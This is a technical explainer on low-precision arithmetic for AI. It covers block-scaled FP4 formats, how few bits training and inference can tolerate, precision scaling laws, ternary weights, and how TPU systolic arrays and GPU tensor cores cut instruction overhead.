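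The last column uses NVFP4, which has blocks of 16 and stores the scale factor as an E4M3 number. The ideal factor here is 0.90 ÷ 6 = 0.15, and the nearest E4M3 value is 0.15625, so the largest number scales to nearly 6 and changes little when rounded. Two of the smaller numbers, 0.11 and −0.37, have larger errors than before, but the sum of squared errors falls from 0.030 to 0.008.

Small blocks also limit how many numbers an extreme value can affect. If the row contained a 12, the MX factor would rise to 2 and six of the original eight numbers would become zero. If a whole matrix shared one factor, a single extreme value could turn millions of numbers into zeros. In a block of 32 it affects at most 31 others, and in a block of 16 at most 15.

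The matrix unit doesn't have to undo the scaling before it multiplies. All the products in a block share the same two factors, one from each input, so the chip can add up the products of the FP4 values first and apply the factors once at the end:

sum for the block = scale A × scale B × (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a₃₂b₃₂)

In MX, multiplying by a scale factor only requires adding to the exponent. NVFP4 needs a real multiplication, but only once for every 16 products. Dally's test chip used a similar scheme, with one scale factor for every 64 numbers, and ran 4-bit arithmetic just as fast with scaling as without it.

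The scale factors take up space, so "4-bit" formats use slightly more than four bits per number:

MXFP4: (32 × 4 + 8) ÷ 32 = 4.25 bits
NVFP4: (16 × 4 + 8) ÷ 16 = 4.5 bits

NVFP4 also has a 32-bit factor for each matrix because E4M3 alone cannot cover the range of a 16-bit format, as *M2XFP* (2026) explains. This factor adds almost nothing to the storage per number because millions of numbers share it. An 8-bit MX format uses 8.25 bits per number, so switching from it to NVFP4 cuts storage by a factor of 1.83 rather than 2.

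Designers are still adjusting the scale factors. A scale factor is never negative, so the sign bit in NVFP4's E4M3 factor is wasted. *MXCode* (2026) describes a variant that gives this bit to the exponent, which extends the range enough that the matrix no longer needs an extra factor of its own. Version 1.1 of the MX standard, released in October 2026, keeps the power-of-two factor and blocks of 32.

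### When each format reached commercial chips

FP32 was the usual format for neural networks when GPUs took over their training in the early 2010s. The shorter floating-point formats followed on data-center accelerators in this order:

| Format | NVIDIA | Other makers |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 | P100, 2016 | |
| BF16 | A100, 2020 | Google's TPU v2, 2017 |
| FP8 | H100, 2022 | Google's Ironwood TPU, 2025 |
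| FP4 | Blackwell, 2024 | AMD's CDNA 4 chips, 2025 |

Software could use block scaling before 2024, but Chen and colleagues note that the A100 and H100 had no native support for it. Blackwell applies the scale factors in hardware, for both MX and NVFP4, and AMD's CDNA 4 also takes MX inputs directly, according to Modular's *MXFormat*.

Google's later move to 8 bits made its progress look faster in the Ironwood generation. The Next Platform's *With “Ironwood” TPU, Google Pushes The AI Accelerator To The Floor* puts Ironwood's peak rate at ten times that of the earlier TPU v5p, but it compares an 8-bit rate with a 16-bit (BF16) one. The shorter numbers account for a factor of two, which leaves a factor of five.

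NVIDIA took six years to go from 16 bits to 8 and two more to go from 8 to 4. The shortest format on Rubin, in 2026, is still 4 bits. If FP4 takes three to four years to come into wide use, as earlier formats did, most of its benefit will arrive around 2027 or 2028.

### What is left below 4 bits

Precision can be halved only twice more, from 4 bits to 2 and from 2 to 1. This limits the hardware gain even if models still work at those lengths.

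Going below FP4 can save little more in the multiplier. The move from FP32 to FP4 already eliminated 572 of the 576 one-digit products, more than 99%. At 1 bit, every number is either +1 or −1, so a single logic gate can compute the product, which is +1 if the signs match and −1 if they don't. Hubara and colleagues built neural networks this way in 2016, replacing multiply-accumulates with sign comparisons and counting. If 20 of 32 pairs match, the total is 20 − 12 = 8. They expected to use at least 99% less energy than existing hardware, but that hardware used much longer numbers, so a chip that already uses FP4 has most of that saving.

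The energy and time for delivering numbers can keep falling, but the scale factors don't shrink with the numbers they serve:

| Bits for each number | With 8-bit factors, blocks of 32 | With 8-bit factors, blocks of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.25 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 |

If a chip's speed depended only on how fast numbers arrive, halving the number of bits twice would make it 3.4 times as fast with MX blocks and 3.0 times as fast with NVFP4 blocks, instead of 4 times. Larger blocks would reduce the overhead, but each extreme value would then make more of the other values in its block less accurate.

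Accumulation reduces the gain further. An exact total for a block of 32 products takes 14 bits in FP4 and seven with 1-bit numbers, so it shrinks by half while the inputs shrink to a quarter. Under the MX specification, sums over many blocks should also come out in FP32, whatever the length of the inputs. Suppose scale factors and accumulation take 30% of the resources used by a 4-bit operation and stay the same, while everything else halves each time the input length halves. The resources needed then fall to 65% after one halving and 47.5% after two, a gain of 2.1 times. Even if everything else took no resources, the gain couldn't exceed 3.3 times.

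Designers can also use fewer bits for the running totals in the accumulator. *MIAO* (2026) reports that cutting the accumulator's mantissa from seven bits to five in an 8-bit MX matrix unit reduces its area by 12.7% and its energy by 13.9%. Cutting the exponent from eight bits to five saves only 2.6% of the area and 0.9% of the energy. There is also a limit to how short the totals can be, because totals with too few bits lose the small products added to them.

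Replacing floating-point numbers with integers of the same length might save more. Chen and colleagues estimate that an integer version of NVFP4 would need 38% less energy, though it matches FP4's accuracy only with extra processing. For 8-bit numbers, *FP8 versus INT8 for efficient deep learning inference* (2023) estimates that E4M3 needs 53% more hardware than integers do. But *LLM-FP4* found that 4-bit integer and floating-point units have similar areas, and that the integer multiplier is twice as large as the floating-point one. The size of the gain therefore depends heavily on how the designer builds the accumulator, and switching to integers can provide it only once.

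## How few bits AI models can tolerate

Circuits for 2-bit or 1-bit numbers would be useful only if models still worked at that precision, and the limit differs between training a model, running it and storing it. Training is the hardest to do in few bits. Speeding up its arithmetic requires short versions of the weights, the activations (the numbers that pass between layers) and the gradients, and rounding errors can build up over many thousands of steps. Generating text involves no gradients, and during decode most of the benefit comes from having fewer bytes of weights to read. Storage is the easiest because software can unpack a weight into a longer format before the chip multiplies it, so a model can have 4-bit weights even if the chip does no 4-bit arithmetic.

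### Why rounding errors need not add up

Whether rounding is biased can matter more than how coarse it is. Suppose one entry of a result matrix is the sum of 10,000 products, each either +1 or −1 at random. The total is then typically about 100 above or below zero. If rounding changes each product by 0.1 in a random direction, the errors mostly cancel and change the total by about 10. If all the errors go in the same direction, they add up to 1,000, which is ten times the typical size of the total.

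Training can also tolerate some random error because it is already noisy. Each step uses a small sample of the training text, so its gradients only approximate the best way to change the weights, and the deviations average out over many steps. Errors don't average out when numbers round to zero every time, which was the main problem when researchers first trained models in 16 bits.

### Sixteen bits

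Suppose a weight stored in FP16 starts at 1 and should grow by 1/4,096 at every step. FP16 numbers just above 1 are 1/1,024 apart, so 1 + 1/4,096 rounds back to 1. After 4,096 steps the weight is still 1 when it should be 2.

Narang, Diamos and colleagues (2017) avoided this in *Mixed Precision Training* by keeping a copy of the weights, called master weights, in FP32. The chip rounds the master weights to 16 bits for the forward and backward passes, then adds each update to the FP32 copy. On a Mandarin speech-recognition model, this matched the accuracy of training entirely in FP32, while updating the FP16 weights directly caused a relative accuracy loss of 80%.

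Some gradients are too small for FP16 even before the update, because the format turns anything below 2^−24 into zero. Loss scaling fixes this by enlarging the loss, the measure of prediction error that training tries to reduce. Multiplying the loss by 8 before the backward pass makes every gradient eight times as large, and the software divides the gradients by 8 before updating the master weights. An object-detection network called Multibox SSD failed to train in FP16 without loss scaling but scored 77.1% with it, compared with 76.9% in FP32.

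BF16's wider range lets it represent small gradients without scaling. *A Study of BFLOAT16 for Deep Learning Training* (2019), from Intel and Facebook, tested it on image, speech, language and recommendation models. BF16 matched FP32's results in the same number of steps and with the same settings.

### Eight bits

The step to 8 bits took longer. NVIDIA's H100 supported FP8 from 2022, but according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), no open-source large model had been trained with FP8 before DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese lab DeepSeek described in December 2024. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) argues that earlier FP8 methods were too unstable to save money, and cites DeepSeek's decision to write its own low-level software as confirmation.

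That software solved two problems. One was extreme values, which were a problem because earlier methods applied a single scale factor to a whole row or matrix. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains that DeepSeek gave a separate factor to every 128 consecutive activations and to every 128-by-128 square of weights. These small groups let DeepSeek use E4M3 for gradients too, instead of E5M2, which has a wider range.

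The other problem was that the FP8 matrix unit on the H800, the GPU that DeepSeek used, kept only about 14 bits of each running total. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, this caused errors of up to nearly 2%. DeepSeek's software therefore moved the partial total into an FP32 register after every 128 products.

DeepSeek tested the method on two smaller models, training each on about a trillion tokens. The loss stayed within 0.25% of the BF16 loss, a difference no larger than the random variation between training runs. DeepSeek then trained V3 itself on 14.8 trillion tokens. The attention operations, the output layer and several other parts of V3 still used 16 or 32 bits rather than 8, as did the master weights and accumulated gradients. One sensitive group of activations used a custom 12-bit format.

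### Four bits

For *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), NVIDIA trained a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4 and compared it with the same model trained in FP8:

| Test | FP8 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 62.62 | 62.58 |
| Mathematics, average | 86.20 | 86.88 |
| Multilingual, average | 77.93 | 80.24 |
| Common sense, average | 77.29 | 76.75 |
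| Code, average | 59.52 | 56.67 |

NVIDIA suspects that noise in the tests explains the lower coding score. The loss was less than 1% above the FP8 model's for most of the run and slightly more than 1.5% above it at the end. The final gap is about six times as large as the one DeepSeek allowed for FP8, even though NVIDIA's baseline was already an 8-bit model.

NVIDIA used four methods to make the FP4 training run possible. One was to keep about 16% of the linear layers (the layers that multiply by a weight matrix) in BF16, most of them at the end of the network. When every linear layer used FP4, training diverged, meaning the loss rose instead of falling.

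NVIDIA also rounded gradients up or down at random, a method called stochastic rounding. Suppose a gradient is 0.1 after scaling, between the FP4 values 0 and 0.5. Ordinary rounding always gives 0, but stochastic rounding gives 0.5 one time in five and 0 otherwise, so the average is still 0.1. This makes individual gradients less accurate but removes the bias that ordinary rounding introduces.

Hadamard transforms deal with extreme values. They replace a group of numbers with sums and differences of the whole group, which spreads a large value over all of them. With four numbers, the transform adds or subtracts them in four patterns and halves the results:

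```
8, 0, 0, 0   becomes   4, 4, 4, 4
1, 2, 3, 4   becomes   5, −1, −2, 0

before:   8×1 + 0×2 + 0×3 + 0×4       =  8
after:    4×5 + 4×(−1) + 4×(−2) + 4×0  =  8
```

The sum of products doesn't change if both inputs go through the same transform, so the chip never has to undo it. NVIDIA used groups of 16 and flipped some signs at random, so no regular pattern in the data could line up with the transform and produce a new extreme value. NVIDIA applied the transform only when computing weight gradients, because it found no measurable benefit elsewhere.

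The fourth method makes the forward and backward passes use the same rounded weights. The backward pass reads the weight matrix in the other direction, so scale factors that run along rows would make it round the weights differently. NVIDIA gave each 16-by-16 square of weights one scale factor, which is the same in both directions.

Removing any of the four made the loss worse. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) gives an idea of their relative importance in smaller models. With all the methods and the paper's own extra correction, the loss was 0.59% higher than with BF16. The gap rose to 0.66% without stochastic rounding, 0.73% without Hadamard transforms and 0.91% without higher precision in the last four layers.

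### Larger 4-bit training runs in 2026

NVIDIA has since used the same approach for much larger models. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 120 billion parameters, only some of which are used for each token. It was trained on 25 trillion tokens, and by the end of training, 7% of its weights had a gradient of exactly zero. In a smaller model, training in NVFP4 produced about three times as many zero gradients as BF16, because it rounded tiny gradients to zero. Losing these gradients seems to have done little harm. When NVIDIA switched the larger model to an 8-bit format late in training, the loss improved but the test scores didn't.

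*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model with 550 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens. NVIDIA took three snapshots of the model during the run, switched them from 4-bit precision to BF16 and trained each for another 74 billion tokens, rather than training a second copy entirely in BF16. On average, the loss was less than 0.4% higher in 4 bits than in BF16. This could understate the gap, since 74 billion tokens in BF16 may not undo all the effects of trillions of tokens in 4 bits.

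The run diverged twice, first after about 8 trillion tokens. NVIDIA traced that divergence to a change that summed the output layer's gradients in BF16 instead of FP32, which lost small contributions to the totals. Going back to FP32 fixed it. NVIDIA couldn't explain the second divergence, at about 16 trillion tokens, but switching everything to BF16 didn't prevent it, so 4-bit rounding was probably not the only cause. Multiplication in 4 bits worked at this scale, but one of the running totals needed more than 16 bits.

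Researchers are still narrowing the gap between 4-bit and BF16 training. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, combined several recent methods, including a less noisy replacement for stochastic rounding. After a trillion tokens, the loss was within 1.2% of BF16 for a model with 8 billion parameters and within 0.81% for one with 30 billion. These gaps were 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points smaller than with NVIDIA's 2025 method. They still had to keep the last 15% of the network in BF16. The smaller model diverged after more than 300 billion tokens when every layer was in 4 bits.

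The MX version of FP4, which has larger blocks and coarser scale factors, may need further corrections. *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how weights can flip back and forth between two values. If a master weight moves from 2.49 to 2.51 in scaled units, its FP4 version jumps from 2 to 3, and a tiny move back reverses the jump. Every 200 steps, the paper's software looks for weights whose rounded version has moved more than four times as far as the master weight, and resets the master weight to the rounded value. A model with 20 billion parameters needed 20% more steps than with BF16 to reach a target loss without these resets, and 5% more with them.

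Wang and colleagues at AMD used only about 2 billion tokens, though. Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of 4-bit methods doesn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and that weaker methods often look better at first. AMD's experiment also simulated FP4 on older chips, so it didn't measure any speedup.

The layers that stay in BF16 limit that gain. Suppose they do 15% of the matrix arithmetic. On NVIDIA's GB200, FP4 is four times as fast as BF16, so the matrix arithmetic takes

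0.15 + 0.85 ÷ 4 = 0.36

of its original time, a speedup of 2.8 times. On the GB300, where FP4 is six times as fast, the speedup is 3.4 times. The newer chip's 4-bit rate is 50% higher, but this training run would be only 24% faster. Running the exempted layers in 8 bits, which NVIDIA also suggests, would recover some of the difference.

### Four-bit weights with eight-bit arithmetic

Many developers now release models with 4-bit weights. Some convert the weights after training, which is called post-training quantization. Others use quantization-aware training, which rounds the weights during training so that the model adapts to the lower precision.

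According to *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b stores its experts in MXFP4, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking stores most of its experts as 4-bit integers. Both keep the attention layers and output layer at higher precision. The experts contain most of the weights and have few extreme values, so quantizing them saves the most memory with the least loss of accuracy.

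Moonshot's larger *Kimi K3* has 2.8 trillion parameters, MXFP4 weights and 8-bit activations. At 4.25 bits each, that many weights take about 1.5 terabytes, compared with 5.6 at 16 bits. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) lists NVFP4 versions of both models alongside the BF16 ones.

These releases don't all use 4-bit arithmetic. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a training phase in which the software rounds the experts' FP32 master weights to FP4 and converts them back to FP8 for the multiplication. This phase follows the main training and is meant to make the finished model faster to run. In models with 8-bit activations, 4-bit weights save memory and reading time, but the chip can't reach its full 4-bit speed because that requires both inputs to be 4-bit.

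To reach that speed, the activations must also use fewer bits. *VR-SparseQuant* (2026) describes converting a version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash this way so that it could run on Rubin's faster FP4 circuits. The converted model scored higher than the original on two of four tests. A trained model can therefore work with both weights and activations in 4 bits, at least on some tasks.

### A scaling law for precision

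Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, tried to predict the cost of lower precision with a formula. They trained 465 small language models, most with 30 to 220 million parameters, in 3 to 16 bits. The formula treats a low-precision model as if it had fewer parameters:

loss = A ÷ N_eff^α + B ÷ D^β + E + damage from later quantization

N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and P the number of bits. N_eff is the effective number of parameters, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. The first two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow, and E is the loss that remains no matter how large they get. The expression in brackets is close to 1 at high precision and falls toward 0 as the number of bits decreases. It appears three times because the weights, the activations and the values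 that attention stores each lose some precision.

Kumar and colleagues assume that the cost of training is proportional to N × D × P, so halving the bits pays for twice as many parameters. The best precision is then the one that gives the most effective parameters for each bit. Setting γ to 4, a round value that reproduces their results, gives:

| Bits | Effective share of parameters | Parameters for the same cost | Effective parameters for the same cost (16 bits = 1) |
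|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 95% | 1× | 1.00 |
| 8 | 65% | 2× | 1.37 |
| 4 | 25% | 4× | 1.07 |
| 2 | 6% | 8× | 0.52 |

They estimated that the best training precision is at the peak, between 7 and 8 bits. They concluded that below 4 bits, a model would have to be more than four times as large to make up for the lost precision.

The last term of the loss formula is the loss added by post-training quantization. In the fitted formula, each bit removed from the weights of a finished model multiplies this added loss by about five, and training on 100 times as many tokens multiplies it by about ten. The researchers suggest that longer training packs more information into each weight, so the same rounding error destroys more. If the weights are rounded to few enough bits, extra training data eventually makes the quantized model worse.

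This matters because developers often train small models on far more data than would make the best use of the training budget, to get a capable model that is cheaper to run. The best ratio for training is about 20 tokens per parameter, but Meta's Llama 3 8B had about 2,000. Kumar and colleagues also found that training at low precision reduces the damage from quantizing a model afterward, which may be one reason why Moonshot and DeepSeek chose quantization-aware training.

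### Testing the estimate against later results

The small loss gap in NVIDIA's successful 4-bit runs isn't enough to refute the estimate of 7 to 8 bits, because a large model's loss changes very little with its size. With the constants that Kumar and colleagues fitted, cutting a 12-billion-parameter model to a quarter of its effective size would raise the loss by only about 1.5%, close to the gap NVIDIA measured. The agreement may be a coincidence, since Kumar and colleagues warn that their constants don't carry over to other models and data, and NVIDIA kept some layers in BF16.

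Results from better rounding methods are stronger evidence against the estimate. Kumar and colleagues used integers and gave all the activations in a matrix a single scale factor, instead of one for each small block. They also rounded only in the forward pass, which made their test easier than real 4-bit training in that respect. *QuEST* (2025), which fits a similar formula to results from an improved training method, finds that 4 bits is slightly better than 3 and consistently better than any higher number of bits. The idea of effective parameters still holds, but the best number of bits depends on the method.

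The best precision also depends on the chip, because speed isn't always inversely proportional to the number of bits. On the GB300, FP4 is three times as fast as FP8, which would raise the 4-bit figure in the table above from 1.07 to 1.60, ahead of 8 bits. Rubin's dense 4-bit rate is only twice its 8-bit rate, so 8 bits would come out ahead again under the same formula. The estimate of 7 to 8 bits is therefore not a lower limit, but it suggests that going from 8 to 4 bits yields less than the doubling on the data sheet.

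### Ternary and binary weights

The best-known models below 4 bits have ternary weights, which can only be −1, 0 or +1, so each weight carries log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits. Multiplying an activation by a ternary weight means adding, subtracting or skipping the activation, so a chip designed for such models would need no multipliers for the weights.

According to *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs* (2026), the BitNet series showed that models trained with ternary weights can match the accuracy of models with full-precision weights. Results from converting existing models are less encouraging. In *Ternary Mamba* (2026), a model with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 55.5% on seven tests at 16 bits and 48.1% after conversion with further training. Rounding its weights to ternary values without further training produced essentially random output. In *Capability-Stratified Degradation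 in Ternary Language Models* (2026), converting a model with 752 million parameters harmed some abilities much more than others across 29 tests. The conversion used only 72 million training tokens, so longer training might have preserved more of the model's abilities.

Ternary and 2-bit weights look best when the goal is to save storage. *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier* cites a study called ParetoQ, which found that they give more accuracy for a given model size in bytes than either 1-bit or 4-bit weights. A model with ternary or 2-bit weights can therefore beat a 4-bit model that takes up the same storage, because it fits in more parameters. QuEST's optimum is higher, at 4 bits, probably because it shortens the activations as well as the weights.

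Ternary weights save much less in training. According to *Baseline Shape Decides the Verdict* (2026), ParetoQ got better results by spending about 90% of the training budget at full precision and switching to few bits only at the end. Models with 2 bits or fewer also needed more tokens to reach their best performance. This recipe produces a smaller model, but training it takes nearly as much compute as training at full precision.

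Current chips don't multiply ternary weights directly either. The speech-recognition model in the *VibeVoice-ASR-BitNet Technical Report* (2026) stores its ternary weights in 2 bits each, one-eighth the space of 16-bit weights, and unpacks them to 8-bit integers before multiplying. Its input and output layers use 6-bit weights because ternary weights made them too inaccurate. *Kimi K3 Cubic 2.5Bit*, an outside developer's version of Moonshot's model, also saves memory with weights that don't match any standard hardware format. Its published speeds, such as 57 tokens per second for a single user, don't show how much accuracy it lost in the conversion.

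The main gap in the evidence is model size. Spectra, a set of models trained with ternary weights, goes up to 3.9 billion parameters, and ParetoQ goes up to 8 billion, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Small models have often been a poor guide to low-precision training. For example, some 4-bit runs diverged only after hundreds of billions of tokens.

### How much information a weight can hold

Models can use fewer than 1.58 bits per weight. QuEST trained stably with 1-bit weights and activations. Ternary weights can also average less than 1.58 bits if one value is more common than the others, using the kind of coding that Dally described.

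The amount of knowledge a model has to store may also limit how low its precision can go. A weight can't hold more bits of information than the number of bits used to store it. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li on knowledge capacity, the number of bits of knowledge a model can store per parameter. If a well-trained model stores 2 bits of knowledge per weight, a billion weights hold 2 billion bits. A model with 1-bit weights would need at least 2 billion weights to hold the same knowledge.

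The amount of knowledge a model must store therefore sets a minimum for its total size rather than for the length of each weight. But a model with shorter weights needs more of them to store the same knowledge. If every weight takes part in processing every token, twice as many weights require twice as many multiply-accumulates, which cancels the benefit of a chip that runs twice as fast on numbers half as long. Mixture-of-experts models avoid part of this extra computation by using only some of their weights for each token. Kimi K3, for example, uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters.

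Kumar and colleagues' formula also favors shortening the weights over shortening the arithmetic. Going from 4 to 2 bits throughout the model cuts the effective parameters to about a quarter, a loss that doubling the speed can't make up for. Shortening only the weights halves the storage per weight and cuts the effective parameters by less than half. Their low-precision runs stopped at 3 bits, so both figures are extrapolations, but the weights-only figure agrees with ParetoQ's result for 2-bit weights. If the pattern holds in large models, storage and decode can still gain from halving the weight precision once more, while training would gain little or nothing from 2-bit arithmetic without better methods.

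## Matrix units and the overhead they removed

Shorter numbers take less energy to multiply, but multiplication uses only a small part of a general-purpose processor's energy. Most of the energy goes to overhead, which matrix units greatly reduce.

### What an instruction costs

To multiply two numbers, a processor reads an instruction from memory, decodes it to find the operation and the location of the inputs, copies the inputs from registers to the multiplier, and stores the result. In *Efficient Embedded Computing*, Dally, Balfour and colleagues (2008) broke down the energy use of a small, efficient processor of the kind found in consumer devices. Supplying instructions took 42% of the energy, supplying data 28%, and the clock and control logic 24%. Arithmetic took the remaining 6%, and two-fifths of that went to supporting work such as calculating memory addresses. Supplying one instruction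 took 119 picojoules, while the operation it controlled took 10.

Most of the instructions in a typical program don't do the arithmetic the user needs. *Snitch* (2020), which describes a small energy-efficient processor, gives the example of a loop that adds up products. Each pass takes two instructions to load the inputs, one to multiply and accumulate, and one to jump back to the start.

Faster processors can have even more overhead, because they use extra circuitry to reorder instructions and run several at once. Dally's 2023 slides give 250 picojoules for an instruction on one such processor, about 7,800 times the energy of the 16-bit integer addition it might perform. GPUs need only about 30 picojoules per instruction. *NVIDIA Tensor Core Evolution* (Patel and Chen, 2025) attributes this lower figure to GPUs' simpler design.

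### One instruction for a whole matrix

Multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices takes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 multiply-accumulates. Done one at a time, they need 64 arithmetic instructions and 128 input reads. The two matrices contain only 32 numbers, so the processor reads each number four times. With a single instruction for the whole multiplication, it can read each number once and use it four times. An instruction overhead of 30 picojoules is then spread across all 64 multiply-accumulates, which is less than 0.5 picojoules each.

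Larger matrices allow more reuse. Two n-by-n matrices contain 2n² numbers and need n³ multiply-accumulates, or n/2 for each number read:

| Matrix size | Input numbers | Multiply-accumulates | Multiply-accumulates per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 32 | 64 | 2 |
| 16 × 16 | 512 | 4,096 | 8 |
| 256 × 256 | 131,072 | 16,777,216 | 128 |

NVIDIA's GPUs first got an instruction that computes four products at once and then, in 2017, instructions that operate on small matrices. The next table uses Dally's estimates, which assume 45-nanometer transistors and 30 picojoules of overhead per instruction. The last column shows how much removing all of the overhead would improve energy efficiency.

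| Instruction | Arithmetic (picojoules) | Overhead as a share of arithmetic | Largest remaining gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit multiply-accumulate | 1.5 | 2,000% | 21× |
| Four 16-bit multiply-accumulates | 6 | 500% | 6× |
| 16-bit matrix multiplication | 110 | 27% | 1.27× |
| 8-bit integer matrix multiplication | 160 | 19% | 1.19× |

Dally's slide instead lists overheads of 22% and 16% for the two matrix instructions. These figures are closer to the overhead's share of the total (30 ÷ 140 is 21%), so the limits in the table are probably more accurate than 1.22 and 1.16. Dally credits complex instructions with a factor of about 12.5 in NVIDIA's thousandfold speedup over ten years, and later instructions cannot repeat that gain by cutting the same overhead.

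The limit applies only to fetching and decoding instructions and reading their inputs from registers. Moving data between the chip's larger memories adds further overhead, which designers can still reduce.

### How data moves through a systolic array

Google's first TPU went into its data centers in 2015. It used a systolic array, a grid of multiply-accumulate circuits that pass numbers to their neighbors every clock cycle. Each circuit holds one weight in place while inputs move from left to right and running totals move down.

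Suppose a two-by-two grid of circuits holds the weights 5 and 6 in its top row and 7 and 8 in its bottom row, and the chip multiplies the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by these weights. The top row of circuits receives 1 and then 3. The bottom row starts one tick later and receives 2 and then 4, so that each input arrives at the same time as the total from the circuit above.

| Tick | Top left (5) | Top right (6) | Bottom left (7) | Bottom right (8) |
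|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1×5 = 5 | | | |
| 2 | 3×5 = 15 | 1×6 = 6 | 5 + 2×7 = 19 | |
| 3 | | 3×6 = 18 | 15 + 4×7 = 43 | 6 + 2×8 = 22 |
| 4 | | | | 18 + 4×8 = 50 |

The totals leaving the bottom row are 19, 22, 43 and 50, the four entries of the result. The chip read each input from memory once but used it twice. Half of the circuits were idle on average, but with a long stream of inputs nearly all of them work on every tick.

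The TPU's grid had 256 rows and 256 columns, so each input served 256 multiply-accumulates. Jouppi, Young and colleagues explain in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (2017) that Google chose this design because reading a large on-chip memory takes much more energy than arithmetic. The grid's 65,536 circuits ran at 700 million clock cycles per second, for a peak of 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The chip took 256 cycles to load a new set of weights and could do so while still using the previous set.

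A single 12-byte instruction could send a whole batch of inputs through the grid. For a batch of 200, that is about 13 million multiply-accumulates. Control circuits took up only 2% of the chip's area.

### The gains from Google's first TPU

Google started the TPU project in 2013, after estimating that three minutes of voice search per user per day would force it to double its data center capacity. The goal was ten times the performance of GPUs for the same cost. The TPU could only run trained models, and Google continued to train them on GPUs.

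Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with two other chips in Google's data centers, Intel's Haswell processor and NVIDIA's K80 GPU. They used six programs that represented 95% of Google's demand for running neural networks. Two were simple layered networks, two were recurrent networks, which process text or speech step by step, and two were convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. On an average weighted by how much Google used each kind, the TPU was 29 times as fast as Haswell and 15 times as fast as one of the K80's two processors. Its performance per watt, counting the power of the whole server, was 17 to 34 times Haswell's and 14 to 16 times the K80's.

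These ratios overstate the effect of the matrix unit alone. The TPU used 8-bit integers, while the K80 ran in floating point and had no matrix unit. Response-time limits also favored the TPU. One program had to answer 99% of requests within 7 milliseconds, which limited Haswell to 42% of its maximum throughput and the K80 to 37%, while the TPU reached 80%. The paper attributes this to the TPU's simple design, which made running times predictable.

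The TPU's speedup over Haswell ranged from 1.2 to 71 times, depending on the program. On average it reached only 23% of its peak, mostly because the grid was waiting for weights from memory. A larger grid would have made this worse. One of the recurrent networks used 600-by-600 matrices, which the TPU had to process in 256-by-256 pieces:

- With a 256-by-256 grid, it needed nine steps of 2 microseconds, or 18 in total.
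- With a 512-by-512 grid, it would have needed four steps of 8 microseconds, or 32 in total, because each step loads four times as many weights.

In their model, doubling the grid's width and height quadrupled peak performance but slightly reduced average performance. Today's models have much larger matrices, which suit larger grids, but part of the grid still goes unused whenever a matrix doesn't fill it.

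### How data moves through a tensor core

NVIDIA introduced its matrix unit, the tensor core, with the V100 GPU in 2017. According to Patel and Chen, NVIDIA added the tensor cores only a few months before the design was final. A tensor core can multiply two 4-by-4 matrices per clock cycle. Each of the V100's processor blocks, which NVIDIA calls streaming multiprocessors, has eight tensor cores that can together perform 1,024 FLOP per cycle.

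A tensor core is part of a programmable processor, so its data takes a different route from the TPU's. On the V100:

1. The program's threads, which are streams of instructions running in parallel, copy a piece of each matrix from HBM into registers and from there into shared memory, the block's staging area.
2. They load smaller pieces back into registers, and each thread holds a few of the numbers.
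3. A matrix instruction sends the numbers from a group of threads through the tensor core, which multiplies them and adds the products to the running totals.
4. The totals return to registers, and the threads eventually copy them back to memory.

The design is flexible because the threads can do other work on the totals before storing them. But the registers must hold inputs, totals and data in transit, so they fill up quickly. NVIDIA has since moved more and more of this data out of the registers.

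### Larger tiles, less waiting and more area

The tile, the block of the result that one instruction works on, has grown much larger since the V100. Computing a tile of M rows and N columns uses each set of M + N inputs for M × N multiply-accumulates, so larger tiles allow more reuse of each input. The figures below are for 16-bit numbers. They come from Patel and Chen and from a paper by Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, *FlashAttention-4*, which describes software for a later GPU.

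| GPU | FLOP per tick per block | Tile | Multiply-accumulates per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100, 2017 | 1,024 | 8 × 8 | 4 |
| A100, 2020 | 2,048 | 16 × 8 | 5 |
| H100, 2022 | 4,096 | up to 64 × 256 | 51 |
| B200, 2024 | 8,192 | up to 128 × 256 | 85 |

On-chip memory limits how large tiles can be. A 128-by-256 tile of 32-bit totals takes up 128 kilobytes, half the tensor memory in each of the B200's blocks. Doubling the tile in both directions would take 512 kilobytes, twice what a block has. NVIDIA eases this limit by letting two neighboring blocks work on one tile, so that each stores only half of one of the inputs.

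Large tiles are also hard to fill when operators divide a model among many GPUs, because each GPU then computes a smaller piece of the result. NVIDIA avoided this problem in Rubin by lengthening the sums instead of enlarging the tile. It says Rubin's tensor cores take in twice as many numbers for each running total, which doubles their throughput per tick. The doubling probably applies only to the shorter formats. If it applied to 16-bit numbers too, Rubin's published 16-bit rate would imply a clock speed of about 1.1 billion ticks per second, compared with 1.85 billion for the B200.

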